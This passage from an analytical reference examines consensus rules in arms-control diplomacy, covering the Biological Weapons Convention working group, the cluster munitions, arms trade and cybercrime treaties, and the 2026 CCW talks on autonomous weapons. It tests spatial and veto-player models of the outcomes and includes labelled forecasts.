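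Meyer arranged an extra session for February 2026. During that week the agreed share of the draft rose from about 60 to 75 percent, as Guthrie (2026) reports in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*. By the end of the August session it had reached 93.5 percent, including text agreed only in informal meetings.

These percentages are weak evidence of how likely a deal is, because states accept each paragraph provisionally and are not bound by it if the whole report fails. Guthrie's *WG9* (2026) reports that on the first day in August, delegations refused in the formal session to confirm paragraphs they had accepted informally. The unresolved issues are also the hardest. Members disagree on whether the new bodies must decide by consensus, on whether the annual meeting may take decisions between review conferences, and on sanctions and refused exports. Guthrie's *A clustering of issues*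 (2026) quotes a facilitator who saw "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone" on sanctions.

The United States has changed its behaviour again since 2024. At the December 2024 session Britain, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that a majority of members could call a special conference over Russia's objection. In August 2026, under President Trump, the United States alone opposed letting donors other than member states pay into the cooperation fund. In *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie calls this an apparent change of national policy. The United States was also the only state to hold out against wording on fair geographical and gender representation among the scientific experts. A forecaster who in 2024 counted Russia and Iran as the only likely objectors would now have to add the United States.

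### The American proposal for AI-based verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Taken at face value, this reversed the US refusal of 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan afterwards. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, describes the lunchtime event in Geneva that December at which Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno explained the proposal. DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He returned to verification only in the last paragraph of his speech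 and did not link it to AI.

Fluegel agrees that AI will not solve the verification problem, but argues that diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and build on it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* makes the legal point that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. Software might sort declarations and satellite images, but states must first be obliged to make declarations and admit visitors.

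A spatial model's forecast depends on whether the American ideal point has moved. Someone who coded the speech might put it at 40, which would raise the veto-player cap from 0 to 60, the limit set by China's position. American conduct in the Working Group suggests a much lower number. The United States has accepted that there should be a group on verification, but in February 2026 it wanted to confine that group to the convention's core bans, and in August it raised questions about the words "legally-binding". That fits an ideal point between 0 and 10, which would put the cap at no more than 20. The cap is therefore 40 to 60 points higher if the forecaster believes two sentences in the speech.

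### Trading verification for cooperation

Many developing countries want easier access to biological technology and an end to refused export licences, while many richer countries want checks on compliance. In two-issue models, the two sides could break the deadlock by trading concessions on these demands.

Suppose state V wants 80 on verification and 20 on cooperation, and cares twice as much about verification as about cooperation. State C wants the reverse and cares twice as much about cooperation. With no agreement, both issues stay at 0. If they negotiate each issue separately, C accepts at most 40 on verification and V at most 40 on cooperation. Each state's loss is the weighted sum of its distances from what it wants, which is 180 points if the talks fail and 100 if both issues end at 40. A package of 80 on both issues cuts each state's loss to 60, even though each accepts twice as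 much on the other's priority as it would in separate talks.

The gain depends entirely on the difference in salience. If V and C care equally about the two issues, each loses 60 at 40-40 and 60 at 80-80, so linking the issues gains them nothing. The history of the convention is closer to this case. Exporting states regard the right to refuse an export licence as a defence against biological weapons, so they value it for the same reason they value verification. In *Some progress in clusters* (2026), Guthrie describes the quarrel over export refusals as decades old and probably the hardest issue before the group.

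A state that is content with the status quo on both issues is harder to win over. It loses nothing if the talks fail, and any package of verification and cooperation leaves it worse off. The United States was in roughly this position in July 2001, because it disliked the inspections and wanted to protect its export controls. Only a gain on a third issue could have secured its agreement. If such a state wants a 60-point move on that issue, gets it, and cares about all three issues equally, it will tolerate up to 60 points of movement on the other two combined.

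Fluegel is in effect looking for that third issue, and suggests that the United States could supply American AI tools to poorer members for biomedical research and for their annual reports. This would count as cooperation under Article X and also serve Washington's wish to export its technology. Guthrie reports no such proposal among the American positions at the 2026 sessions.

The cooperation offered to countries in return for accepting inspectors may also be worth less than it seems, because the funding is voluntary. India pointed out in August that the fund had begun as a compulsory charge on all members and had become voluntary in the search for consensus. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute by itself if the EU could not. Guthrie warned that the new body will be "a paper exercise" if it merely channels money that governments would have spent anyway.

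Small trades have worked. On 12 February 2026 the meeting provisionally adopted a package of four disputed paragraphs on offers of help and related databases, which the Pakistani delegate Husham Ahmed had put together. Canada accepted the package on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" (United Nations, 2026), and wanted flexibility elsewhere in return.

That principle, applied to the whole report, also helps a state that prefers delay. Drafters have written parallel decisions on the two new bodies so that neither side feels cheated, and Iran insists on equal treatment for all seven subjects. A dispute about sanctions can then hold up a scientific committee that nearly everybody wants, and in December 2024 Russia needed only to insist on the link. Some delegates have begun to ask privately whether another forum might work better. Guthrie (2026), in *The final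 day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of biological weapons the obvious choice because it has no cooperation clause to balance.

### A forecast for December 2026

The Working Group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The annual meeting of members follows from 14 to 16 December.

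As of 7 December, this reference puts the chance that members adopt by 16 December a final report recommending both new bodies and the verification group at 40 percent. The estimate gives each likely objector its own probability of letting the report through:

- Russia, 60 percent. It stopped the 2024 consultations and three annual meetings, but has since accepted most of the draft.
- Iran, 75 percent. It used the threat of a veto to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 review conferences, and both still ended with an agreed document.
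- The United States, 85 percent. It has several lone objections but has not made any of them a condition.

If the three decide independently, the chance that none of them blocks is 38 percent. But Russia and Iran announced in August that they would cooperate more closely on the convention, and if Iran follows Russia, the chance rises to 51 percent. Even without a veto, the group could run out of time, as it did in 2025. Guthrie reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was still optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

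The 40 percent forecast would have a Brier score of 0.36 if adoption succeeds and 0.16 if it fails, and neither result would refute it. The veto-player model makes a firmer prediction, that any document members adopt by 16 December will contain no compulsory declarations or inspections and no commitment that verification must be legally binding. A single document containing any of these could refute it. The median and mean of governments' declared positions point to binding verification. These forecasts for December 2026 predate the result.

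## Cluster munitions, the arms trade and cybercrime: when states can vote or leave

Delegates frustrated by the deadlock over biological weapons have talked about moving to another forum, but have not done so. In three other negotiations, governments got around the consensus rule. They wrote a ban on cluster munitions outside the usual forum, took the Arms Trade Treaty to the UN General Assembly after three states blocked it, and negotiated a cybercrime convention under rules that allowed a vote. These cases help separate the effect of the veto from the effect of governments' positions.

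### A ban written outside the CCW

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter small explosives over a wide area. Some of these fail to go off and can kill civilians decades later. The obvious place to restrict them was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols each cover one type of weapon and bind only the states that ratify them. Adding a protocol requires consensus.

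At a CCW conference in November 2006, 26 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, a campaigners' history. Human Rights Watch (2006) named Australia and China among those that refused. On the conference's last day, Norway announced that it would organize talks elsewhere.

According to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012), 46 states meeting in Oslo in February 2007 committed themselves to a ban by the end of 2008. A year later, 82 states signed a similar declaration in Wellington, and only states that had endorsed it could take part in the final conference, in Dublin. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008) allowed a two-thirds vote if states could not reach general agreement, but all 107 participating states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation.

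The entry condition mattered more than the voting rule because it kept the most reluctant states out of the negotiation. In the five-state example, leaving out the state at 10 raises the cap from 20 to 80. The drawback was that the holders of most of the world's stockpiles did not back the ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*.

### The protocol that fifty states refused

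The United States had opposed CCW negotiations on cluster munitions, but changed its mind in 2007. *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the campaign group Article 36, attributes the change to the Oslo talks. The CCW then spent four years negotiating a weaker agreement that the big users could accept.

The chair's text, the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011), banned munitions made before 1980. It also banned newer ones without specified safeguards, but let states delay complying with that rule for up to 12 years. Another clause preserved every obligation under the 2008 ban.

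*Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* (Spector, 2011) made the American case. It argued that countries that could not join the ban held 85 to 90 percent of the world's stockpiles, and that only this protocol would bind them. The 1980 rule alone would cover more than 2 million of the 6 million American munitions. But Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reports several participants and observers as saying that American policy already met or exceeded the draft's requirements. A diplomat from a country in the ban also doubted that anyone still intended to use weapons made before 1980.

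The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) covers the last afternoon of negotiations, 25 November. The United States offered to delete most references to the use of the weapons, so that nobody could read the protocol as permitting it. Costa Rica, speaking for 50 states, replied that the text did not have consensus. When the president asked whether any party opposed adoption, the Honduran delegate expressed surprise at the question. The president then dropped the protocol. Chairs of climate negotiations have overruled one or three objectors, but never an open bloc of this size.

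A weak rule was less acceptable in 2011 than it would have been before the ban. A scale of how strictly the countries outside the ban limit their own cluster munitions helps show why, with the general laws of war at 0, the draft protocol at 30 and a complete ban at 100. All the placements are rough and were made after the talks.

Before 2008, a failure to agree would have left every state at 0. Norway, with an ideal point of 100, would have preferred any rule to that outcome. India considered the draft less than satisfactory but was ready to accept it, so its ideal point might be 20 and its limit 40. Every state could therefore have accepted anything from 0 to 40, including the draft.

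Once the ban existed, its parties had an alternative to a protocol. They were at 100 themselves either way, and many thought the stigma of the ban would gradually restrain the countries outside it. If they expected the stigma to restrain those countries as much as a protocol at 50 would, they would refuse any protocol below 50.

| Government | Ideal point | Expects without a protocol | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
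| Norway, Austria, Mexico and allies | 100 | 50 | 50 to 100 |
| France | 100 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| United States | 30 | 0 | 0 to 60 |
| India | 20 | 0 | 0 to 40 |
| **All** | | | **Nothing** |

If all governments expect the same result from failure, the acceptable range always contains that result, so it can be empty only when their expectations differ. Here the draft fails if Norway and its allies expect more than 30 from the ban alone, and the range is empty if they expect more than 40.

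France had joined the ban but still wanted the protocol. Its ambassador, Eric Danon, argued that regulating a weapon need not legitimize it, just as capping emissions does not mean endorsing pollution up to the cap. The Austrian official Alexander Kmentt told Arms Control Today that, under the draft, parties to the ban were being asked for a "seal of approval for continued use". France and Austria wanted the same outcome but disagreed about how much the ban would achieve alone.

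The fifty states for which Costa Rica spoke were not fully united. Denmark, one of them, said there was value in continuing to work on a protocol. Israel complained that the group included states that had never attended the expert meetings and some that did not belong to the CCW.

In November 2008, 25 states called an earlier CCW text unacceptable, according to Human Rights Watch (2008), writing for the Cluster Munition Coalition, so a forecaster had three years' warning of opposition. By 2011, 76 of the CCW's 119 members had joined the ban on cluster munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*. Placing those 76 states at 100 and the other 43 between 20 and 30 gives a median of 100 and a mean of about 73.

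The veto-player model fits the protocol's failure if the ban is treated as a better fall-back for the ban's supporters. If everyone has a reversion point of 0, the model wrongly predicts an agreement. The median and the mean also gave wrong predictions. All these predictions were calculated after the event.

### The Arms Trade Treaty: one text under two rules

The Arms Trade Treaty sets common standards for international sales of conventional weapons. The United States insisted on adopting it by consensus, according to Global News' *U.N. General Assembly votes to regulate intl arms trade*. A first conference in July 2012 ended without a treaty after the United States, supported by Russia and China, asked for more time. In December, the UN General Assembly voted 133 to none, with 17 abstentions, to hold a final conference. This time, supporters could return to the Assembly for a vote if the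 conference failed to reach consensus.

The final conference met in New York from 18 to 28 March 2013. On the last day, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. They complained that it was flawed and did not ban sales to rebel groups, according to The Moscow Times' *Iran, North Korea, Syria Block UN Arms Trade Treaty*. The conference president, Australian diplomat Peter Woolcott, concluded that there was no consensus.

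More than 90 states, now including the United States, took the treaty to the General Assembly, as Daryl Kimball reports in *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly*. On 2 April the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions and 13 members not voting. The three states that had blocked the treaty voted against it. China, Russia and India abstained, according to MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty with 23 abstentions* (2013).

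The UN General Assembly adopted the same treaty text that had been blocked at the conference five days earlier. The United Nations (2013) report on the conference identifies Woolcott's draft as the annex to document L.3, and the Assembly's resolution, *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), adopts that annex. The main change was the decision rule, from consensus to voting, so three objections could no longer block the treaty. Even with abstaining and absent states counted as voting no, 80 percent of the members supported it.

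The consensus rule still shaped the treaty's content. In the five-state example, replacing unanimity with a rule of four votes out of five lets the chair move the text from 20 to 60. The treaty's supporters did not make the text stricter in the Assembly. Woolcott had drafted it for a conference in which any exporter could block it, and a stricter text might have lost the American support they had only just won. According to a United Nations summary of a later debate, Ecuador, which had abstained, complained that the treaty favoured exporting countries over importing ones. It also objected to a last-minute attempt to redefine consensus.

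A state's vote on a treaty does not reliably predict whether it will join. China abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed, but it never ratified the treaty, and in 2019 President Trump announced that it would withdraw its signature.

For the Arms Trade Treaty, the veto-player model correctly predicts no treaty under consensus and a treaty under majority voting. The median and the mean wrongly predict a treaty under consensus in March as well. These predictions were calculated after the event, although diplomats who supported the treaty correctly forecast an overwhelming vote beforehand.

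### The cybercrime convention: a vote in reserve

Russia proposed a UN convention on cybercrime in 2017, and negotiations began in 2022. The negotiating committee had to seek consensus, but if every effort failed, it could decide by a two-thirds majority of the states voting.

Governments disagreed about the convention's scope. According to GI-TOC (2024), a research group on organized crime, one camp wanted a narrow list of crimes with clear protections for human rights, and the other wanted broad powers to investigate and obtain data. The last scheduled session, in February 2024, ended without a text despite the threat of a vote. A second attempt opened on 29 July.

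Russia complained that the new draft was "oversaturated with human rights safeguards". On the final day, Iran called for separate votes to delete several clauses, including one that barred interpreting the convention to permit the suppression of human rights. Inquirer's *UN approves its 1st treaty targeting cybercrime* reports that 102 states voted to keep that clause and 23, including Russia and India, voted to delete it. Iran lost every vote, according to *The Final Call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024). The committee then adopted the whole convention without a vote, and the General Assembly did the same that December.

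The votes show roughly where governments stood. If deletion of the human rights clause is at 0 on a scale of safeguards and the clause itself is at 40, a state that judges outcomes by distance votes to keep the clause when its ideal point is above 20. On these assumptions, 82 percent of the states voting yes or no were above 20, and 18 percent, including Iran, were below. The result was much better for the median state than for the least willing one. If Iran had held a veto, it could have demanded the deletion as a condition for accepting a convention.

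However, we can't tell from one vote between two texts how far above 20 the median lies. It might be at 40, where the clause is, or at 90. The digital rights group EFF said the remaining safeguards were so weak that states should reject the convention, but governments that shared some of these concerns accepted it anyway.

Under a two-thirds rule, the pivotal state is a third of the way up from the least willing, so the model allows a result below the median. Iran lost by such a large margin on this clause that it would have lost even if keeping the clause had needed two thirds. But a stronger clause might not have reached two thirds, which would explain why the draft was no stronger.

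Russia and others accepted safeguards they disliked because they wanted the rest of the convention, including cooperation on electronic evidence. They may also get another chance to add crimes to the convention's list. The committee agreed on a draft resolution that anticipates talks on a supplementary protocol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty* (2024).

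For the cybercrime convention, the veto-player model is wrong about the human rights clause if Iran is assumed to have a veto, but it fits the outcome under the two-thirds rule. The median correctly predicted that the clause would survive, but the votes are too coarse to test the numerical predictions of either the median or the mean. All these predictions were calculated after the outcome was known.

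### What leaving costs

Norway's decision to bypass consensus had a precedent. The CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, so Canada invited willing states to write a treaty elsewhere, which they completed in 1997. Some US allies with large militaries joined both treaties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

| | Landmine treaty, 1997 | Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 |
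|---|---|---|
| Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan | Joined | Joined |
| Brazil, Poland, Turkey, Ukraine | Joined | Stayed out |
| China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, United States | Stayed out | Stayed out |

Some of the states that joined gave up large stockpiles. Britain had held 39 million of the small explosives inside cluster munitions, and Germany 67 million, according to Article 36's *Anti-cluster bomb norm shows strength at UN talks*. Each had destroyed half its stockpile by 2011. Together they had held 106 million, about as many as the "more than 100 million" that Spector expected the 1980 rule to prohibit in the American arsenal. Human Rights Watch observed in 2008 that many states that agreed to the ban had defended the weapons only a year or two earlier. A treaty negotiated among willing states can therefore change ideal points, which spatial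 models usually take as fixed.

The evidence on countries outside the ban is mixed. The American reversal in 2007 suggests that the Oslo talks put pressure on the United States. In 2008 the Pentagon adopted a policy to end the use of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent after 2018, and a December 2009 law restricted exports of such weapons. But the policy was voluntary, and the Pentagon dropped the deadline in 2017. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

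In 2025 Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which had joined the ban, used cluster munitions. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) counts 1,063 people reported killed or injured that year, 87 percent of them civilians. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that stigma would restrain countries outside the ban, though nobody can observe how much they would have used the weapons without that stigma.

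The fifty may still have been right to refuse the protocol. The Arms Control Association's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who calculated that the draft would have allowed the use until 2026 of every cluster munition made since 1980. Russia has used both old stocks and newly developed models in Ukraine, and the protocol might have left much of that use lawful even if Russia had ratified it.

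A treaty without the main military powers is also harder to keep. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, after its parliament approved the move by 103 votes to 1. Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions* reports that the defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter "when all countries adhere to them", and pointed to Russia. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland also gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty.

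For these governments, the best rule depended on whether a hostile neighbour followed it. A model that gives each state one fixed position cannot represent this. Lithuania's position might be 100 if Russia joined and 0 if Russia did not.

### Broad membership or strict rules

In the five-state example, including the state at 10 lowers the strictest possible rule from 60 to 20. Whether its membership justifies the weaker rule depends on how much of the problem it accounts for. Suppose it holds a share w of the world's stock of some weapon and accepts no limit if it stays out. The average strictness across the stock is then 20 with all five states and 60 × (1 − w) with four. The four-state treaty is stricter on average only if w is below two thirds. If the fifth state holds 85 percent of the stock, the four-state treaty averages 9.

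*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) finds that states can "dramatically" reduce this trade-off if those that want a strict agreement begin among themselves and admit others one after another, in order of their preferences. The order matters because the founders set the terms before the more reluctant states join. The paper tests this idea on the history of the European Union and 20 environmental agreements.

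In the example, the states at 60, 70 and 90 might first agree on 70, their median. The state at 40 prefers 70 to no rule, so it joins. If changes then need unanimity, it cannot lower the rule. If all four had started together under majority voting, the rule could have ended anywhere from 60 to 70, because no other text would win three of the four votes against a text in that range. Starting with the three stricter states secures 70, the top of the range.

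The cluster munitions treaty grew in much this way, from 46 states in Oslo to 107 in Dublin, and had 112 parties by September 2025 (Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025). But sequence alone cannot bring in a state whose limit is below the founders' rule. India, with a limit of 40 on the earlier scale, has no reason to accept a rule of 100 unless staying out becomes worse for it.

Gilligan (2004) shows in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the trade-off follows from assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level. If members can choose different levels, admitting a reluctant state need not weaken anyone else's commitment. In the example, the state at 10 could promise 20 while the other four promise 60, much as countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement.

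The 2011 protocol would have created two such levels, with the ban for states that had joined it and weaker limits for the rest. Fifty states refused because they expected the weaker limits to undermine the ban. Gilligan's way around the trade-off is therefore less useful where a strict rule works partly by stigma, since an official weaker standard can make it less shameful to ignore the stricter one. It suits emission cuts better, because a tonne that Germany cuts counts regardless of what India has promised.

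Evidence from other fields is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* measures how much joint membership of the world trade system increased trade between countries, and finds that cooperation was deepest when the system had the fewest members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the dilemma too simple, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others.

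The chair's 2011 draft contained exact dates, definitions and technical standards, but allowed many cluster munitions. Austria, Mexico and Norway offered a rival text with fewer binding obligations and no definition of the weapon. They argued that only such ambiguity could accommodate otherwise irreconcilable views. The conference never seriously debated their text.

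## Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026: a majority for a treaty and a consensus rule

In 2011 fifty states refused a weak protocol on cluster munitions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), partly because they already had a stricter treaty elsewhere. In November 2026 a larger majority in the same forum wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes these as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Russia refused to negotiate a treaty, and the majority, which this time had no treaty elsewhere, accepted a weak text.

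The talks are a close precedent for other agreements on AI, because they concern a use of the technology and many governments stated their positions in advance. A spatial model is also easy to fit to them after the event, because the obvious source for its scale is the drafts that led to the outcome.

### Twelve years of expert meetings

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every member and adopts its reports by consensus.

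In 2021 the group could not agree because some delegations, particularly India's and Cuba's, objected to most of the draft. The Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, could only issue it as a summary under his own responsibility. As SIPRI notes, this left that year's review conference with little to build on except a proposal to renew the group's mandate. States that object do not always want fewer rules. Cuba was one of the 21 sponsors of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution in favour of future negotiations.

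In 2023 the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025), so no government had to say whether the result would be binding. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Dutch mission in Geneva (Government of the Netherlands), calls this "a carefully crafted formula". The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group for 30 days of formal meetings over three years, working from a single "rolling text".

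Support for negotiating on the basis of that text grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to do so, and a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting that November, United Nations (2025), lists 44, including France, Germany and Pakistan. The women's peace organization WILPF reports that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reports that 66 of these states were CCW members by August. That is just over half of the CCW's 128 members.

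The UN General Assembly was even more supportive. Its 2025 resolution, which 156 states backed, asked the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in an Assembly committee for a stronger text calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstained.

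The expert group had adopted its final report in early September 2026. The report describes the weapons in question, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, requires human judgement and control, and covers risk reduction and accountability. To reach agreement, the members accepted weaker safeguards. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. Løvold writes that American and Russian representatives pushed to delete or water down widely supported provisions. Austria made a similar complaint a week later, telling the committee preparing the review conference that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

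### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference had to decide what the expert group would do next. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol that year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, circulated a slower version. It provided for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

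The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over who could speak. The week before, Russia had blocked the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings. It demanded that observer organizations speak only at the end of the day, and that their segment stop if any member complained of politicized remarks. It was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. On Monday Russia also objected to the review conference's agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the dispute over observers disrupted the opening. Delegates then continued in informal meetings without observers.

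The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR and Politico reports relayed in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

The text then weakened in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts:

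| Time | What the draft would have states do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Brackets around every operative part, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
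| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had disappeared by 3:30. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later.

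Independent reports confirm the beginning and end of this sequence. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the seven-country proposal and the final agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without a commitment to binding rules. The legal news site Jurist, which links to the draft final document, reports a mandate for 2027 and 2028 and says states postponed choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) still reported a Russian block on Friday afternoon. The description of the drafts in between comes from Løvold's account of closed meetings, which is consistent with Politico's report that treaty supporters softened their positions in the final hours.

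### The drafts as a scale

The drafts can be turned into a scale of how firmly a mandate commits the CCW to a treaty. The numbers are this reference's own coding, made after the conference:

- 0: no mandate, so the CCW stops working on the subject.
- 20: "consider and formulate", the mandate of 2023.
- 35: the adopted text.
- 50: negotiate an instrument, whose legal status stays open.
- 80: negotiate a protocol by 2028.
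- 100: complete a binding treaty within a year.

A mandate only allows negotiations to start. Even a mandate at 100 on the scale could end without a treaty, and the scale does not measure how strict a treaty would be.

The rough positions below come from the conference week. They assume that all 98 states in Stop Killer Robots' count belong to the CCW and that those only "open to" a binding instrument would have been content with Schialer's proposal.

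| States | Number | Ideal point |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of a one-year deadline | 12 | 100 |
| Other states for or open to a binding instrument | 86 | 80 |
| States without a clear position | 26 | 50 |
| United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus | 4 | 20 |

The median is 80. It stays there unless more than 33 of the 98 were outsiders or wanted something weaker than a protocol.

With equal weights the mean is 74. If the United States and Russia each count as much as ten other states, it drops to 67, and if each counts as much as fifty, to 51. To bring it down to 35, each would have to count as much as 167 other states, which would give the two 73 percent of the total weight. Part of that weight could reflect salience, since Russia is fighting a war with drones, but no measure of power or salience in the earlier cases produced weights this large.

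The veto-player prediction depends on the reversion point, which is the outcome if talks fail. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* noted in January 2026 that the expert group's mandate would expire that year. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) had already set out the choice between extending, adapting and replacing the mandate. The reversion point was therefore 0, and a state whose preferred position is 20 would accept anything up to 40. Under the proposer formula, a chair who wants 80 should then get 40. The adopted text is at 35.

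If the old mandate had continued, the reversion point would have been 20. Russia would already have had what it wanted, and the model would have predicted no change. The actual result was stricter, so the expiry date helped the majority.

But Russia must have had some reason to mind a lapse, and it gave one in September. It told the preparatory committee that the CCW was the best platform for discussing autonomous weapons and that discussing them elsewhere would be "counterproductive", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It wanted a new mandate for an expert group that would remain a forum for discussions. If the CCW had stopped working on autonomous weapons, treaty supporters would have had good reason to start again in a forum where Russia had no veto.

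The supporters could also have refused. In the model, a state at 80 rejects a text at 35 only if it expects failure to lead to something better than 35, such as a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium, Austria and others gave way because they feared leaving empty-handed. That suggests they did not expect much from an outside treaty, at least not soon.

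### What a forecaster could have known in October

The fit between 35 and a limit of 40 is weak evidence for the model. Russia refused the 2:00 text at 50 and accepted the 3:30 text at 35, so its limit lay between the two and its ideal point between 17.5 and 25. Anyone who places Russia after reading about that night will choose a number in this range, and the model will then reproduce the known outcome.

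Hindsight can enter in three other places. The scale has a point at 35 because the conference produced a text that fit none of the other points. The choice of which groups to count depends on who turned out to matter. Coding the outcome also takes judgement. A reader who treats "elaborate" as a synonym for "formulate" might put it at 25, and one who gives weight to the fact that the group will now write an instrument, not just elements of one, might put it at 45. A score of 45 would be above the limit of 40 and count against the model.

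A fairer test uses only what governments had said by the end of October, when the main documents were public. The 2023 mandate marks 20 on the scale, the General Assembly resolution 50, Schialer's draft 80 and the seven-country proposal 100.

The best evidence for the median is the list of 66 CCW members that were ready to negotiate. These states had spoken of negotiating "an instrument". The median is 80 if they meant a protocol and 50 if they meant only what they said. If just three of the 66 wanted something weaker than a protocol, the median would fall to 50. The 163 votes in the General Assembly don't settle the matter, because they show only that most states preferred a call for negotiations to no call, and the Assembly includes many states outside the CCW.

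To calculate the mean, suppose the seven proposers were at 100, the other 59 ready states at either 50 or 80, the four CCW members that had voted no at 20, and the remaining 58 at 50.

The American and Russian positions were also public. According to Løvold's October articles, both governments preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Their position could be placed at 20, the mandate both had accepted in 2023, or at 10, since that mandate at least mentioned an instrument. The veto-player limit is therefore between 20 and 40.

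| Prediction | Positions known in October | Positions in the conference week |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 50 to 80 | 80 |
| Mean, equal weights | 52 to 66 | 74 |
| Mean, United States and Russia weighted ten times | 48 to 60 | 67 |
| Mean, United States and Russia weighted fifty times | 38 to 46 | 51 |
| Veto players, mandate lapses | At most 20 to 40 | At most 40 |
| Veto players, old mandate continues | 20 | 20 |
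| **Result** | | **35** |
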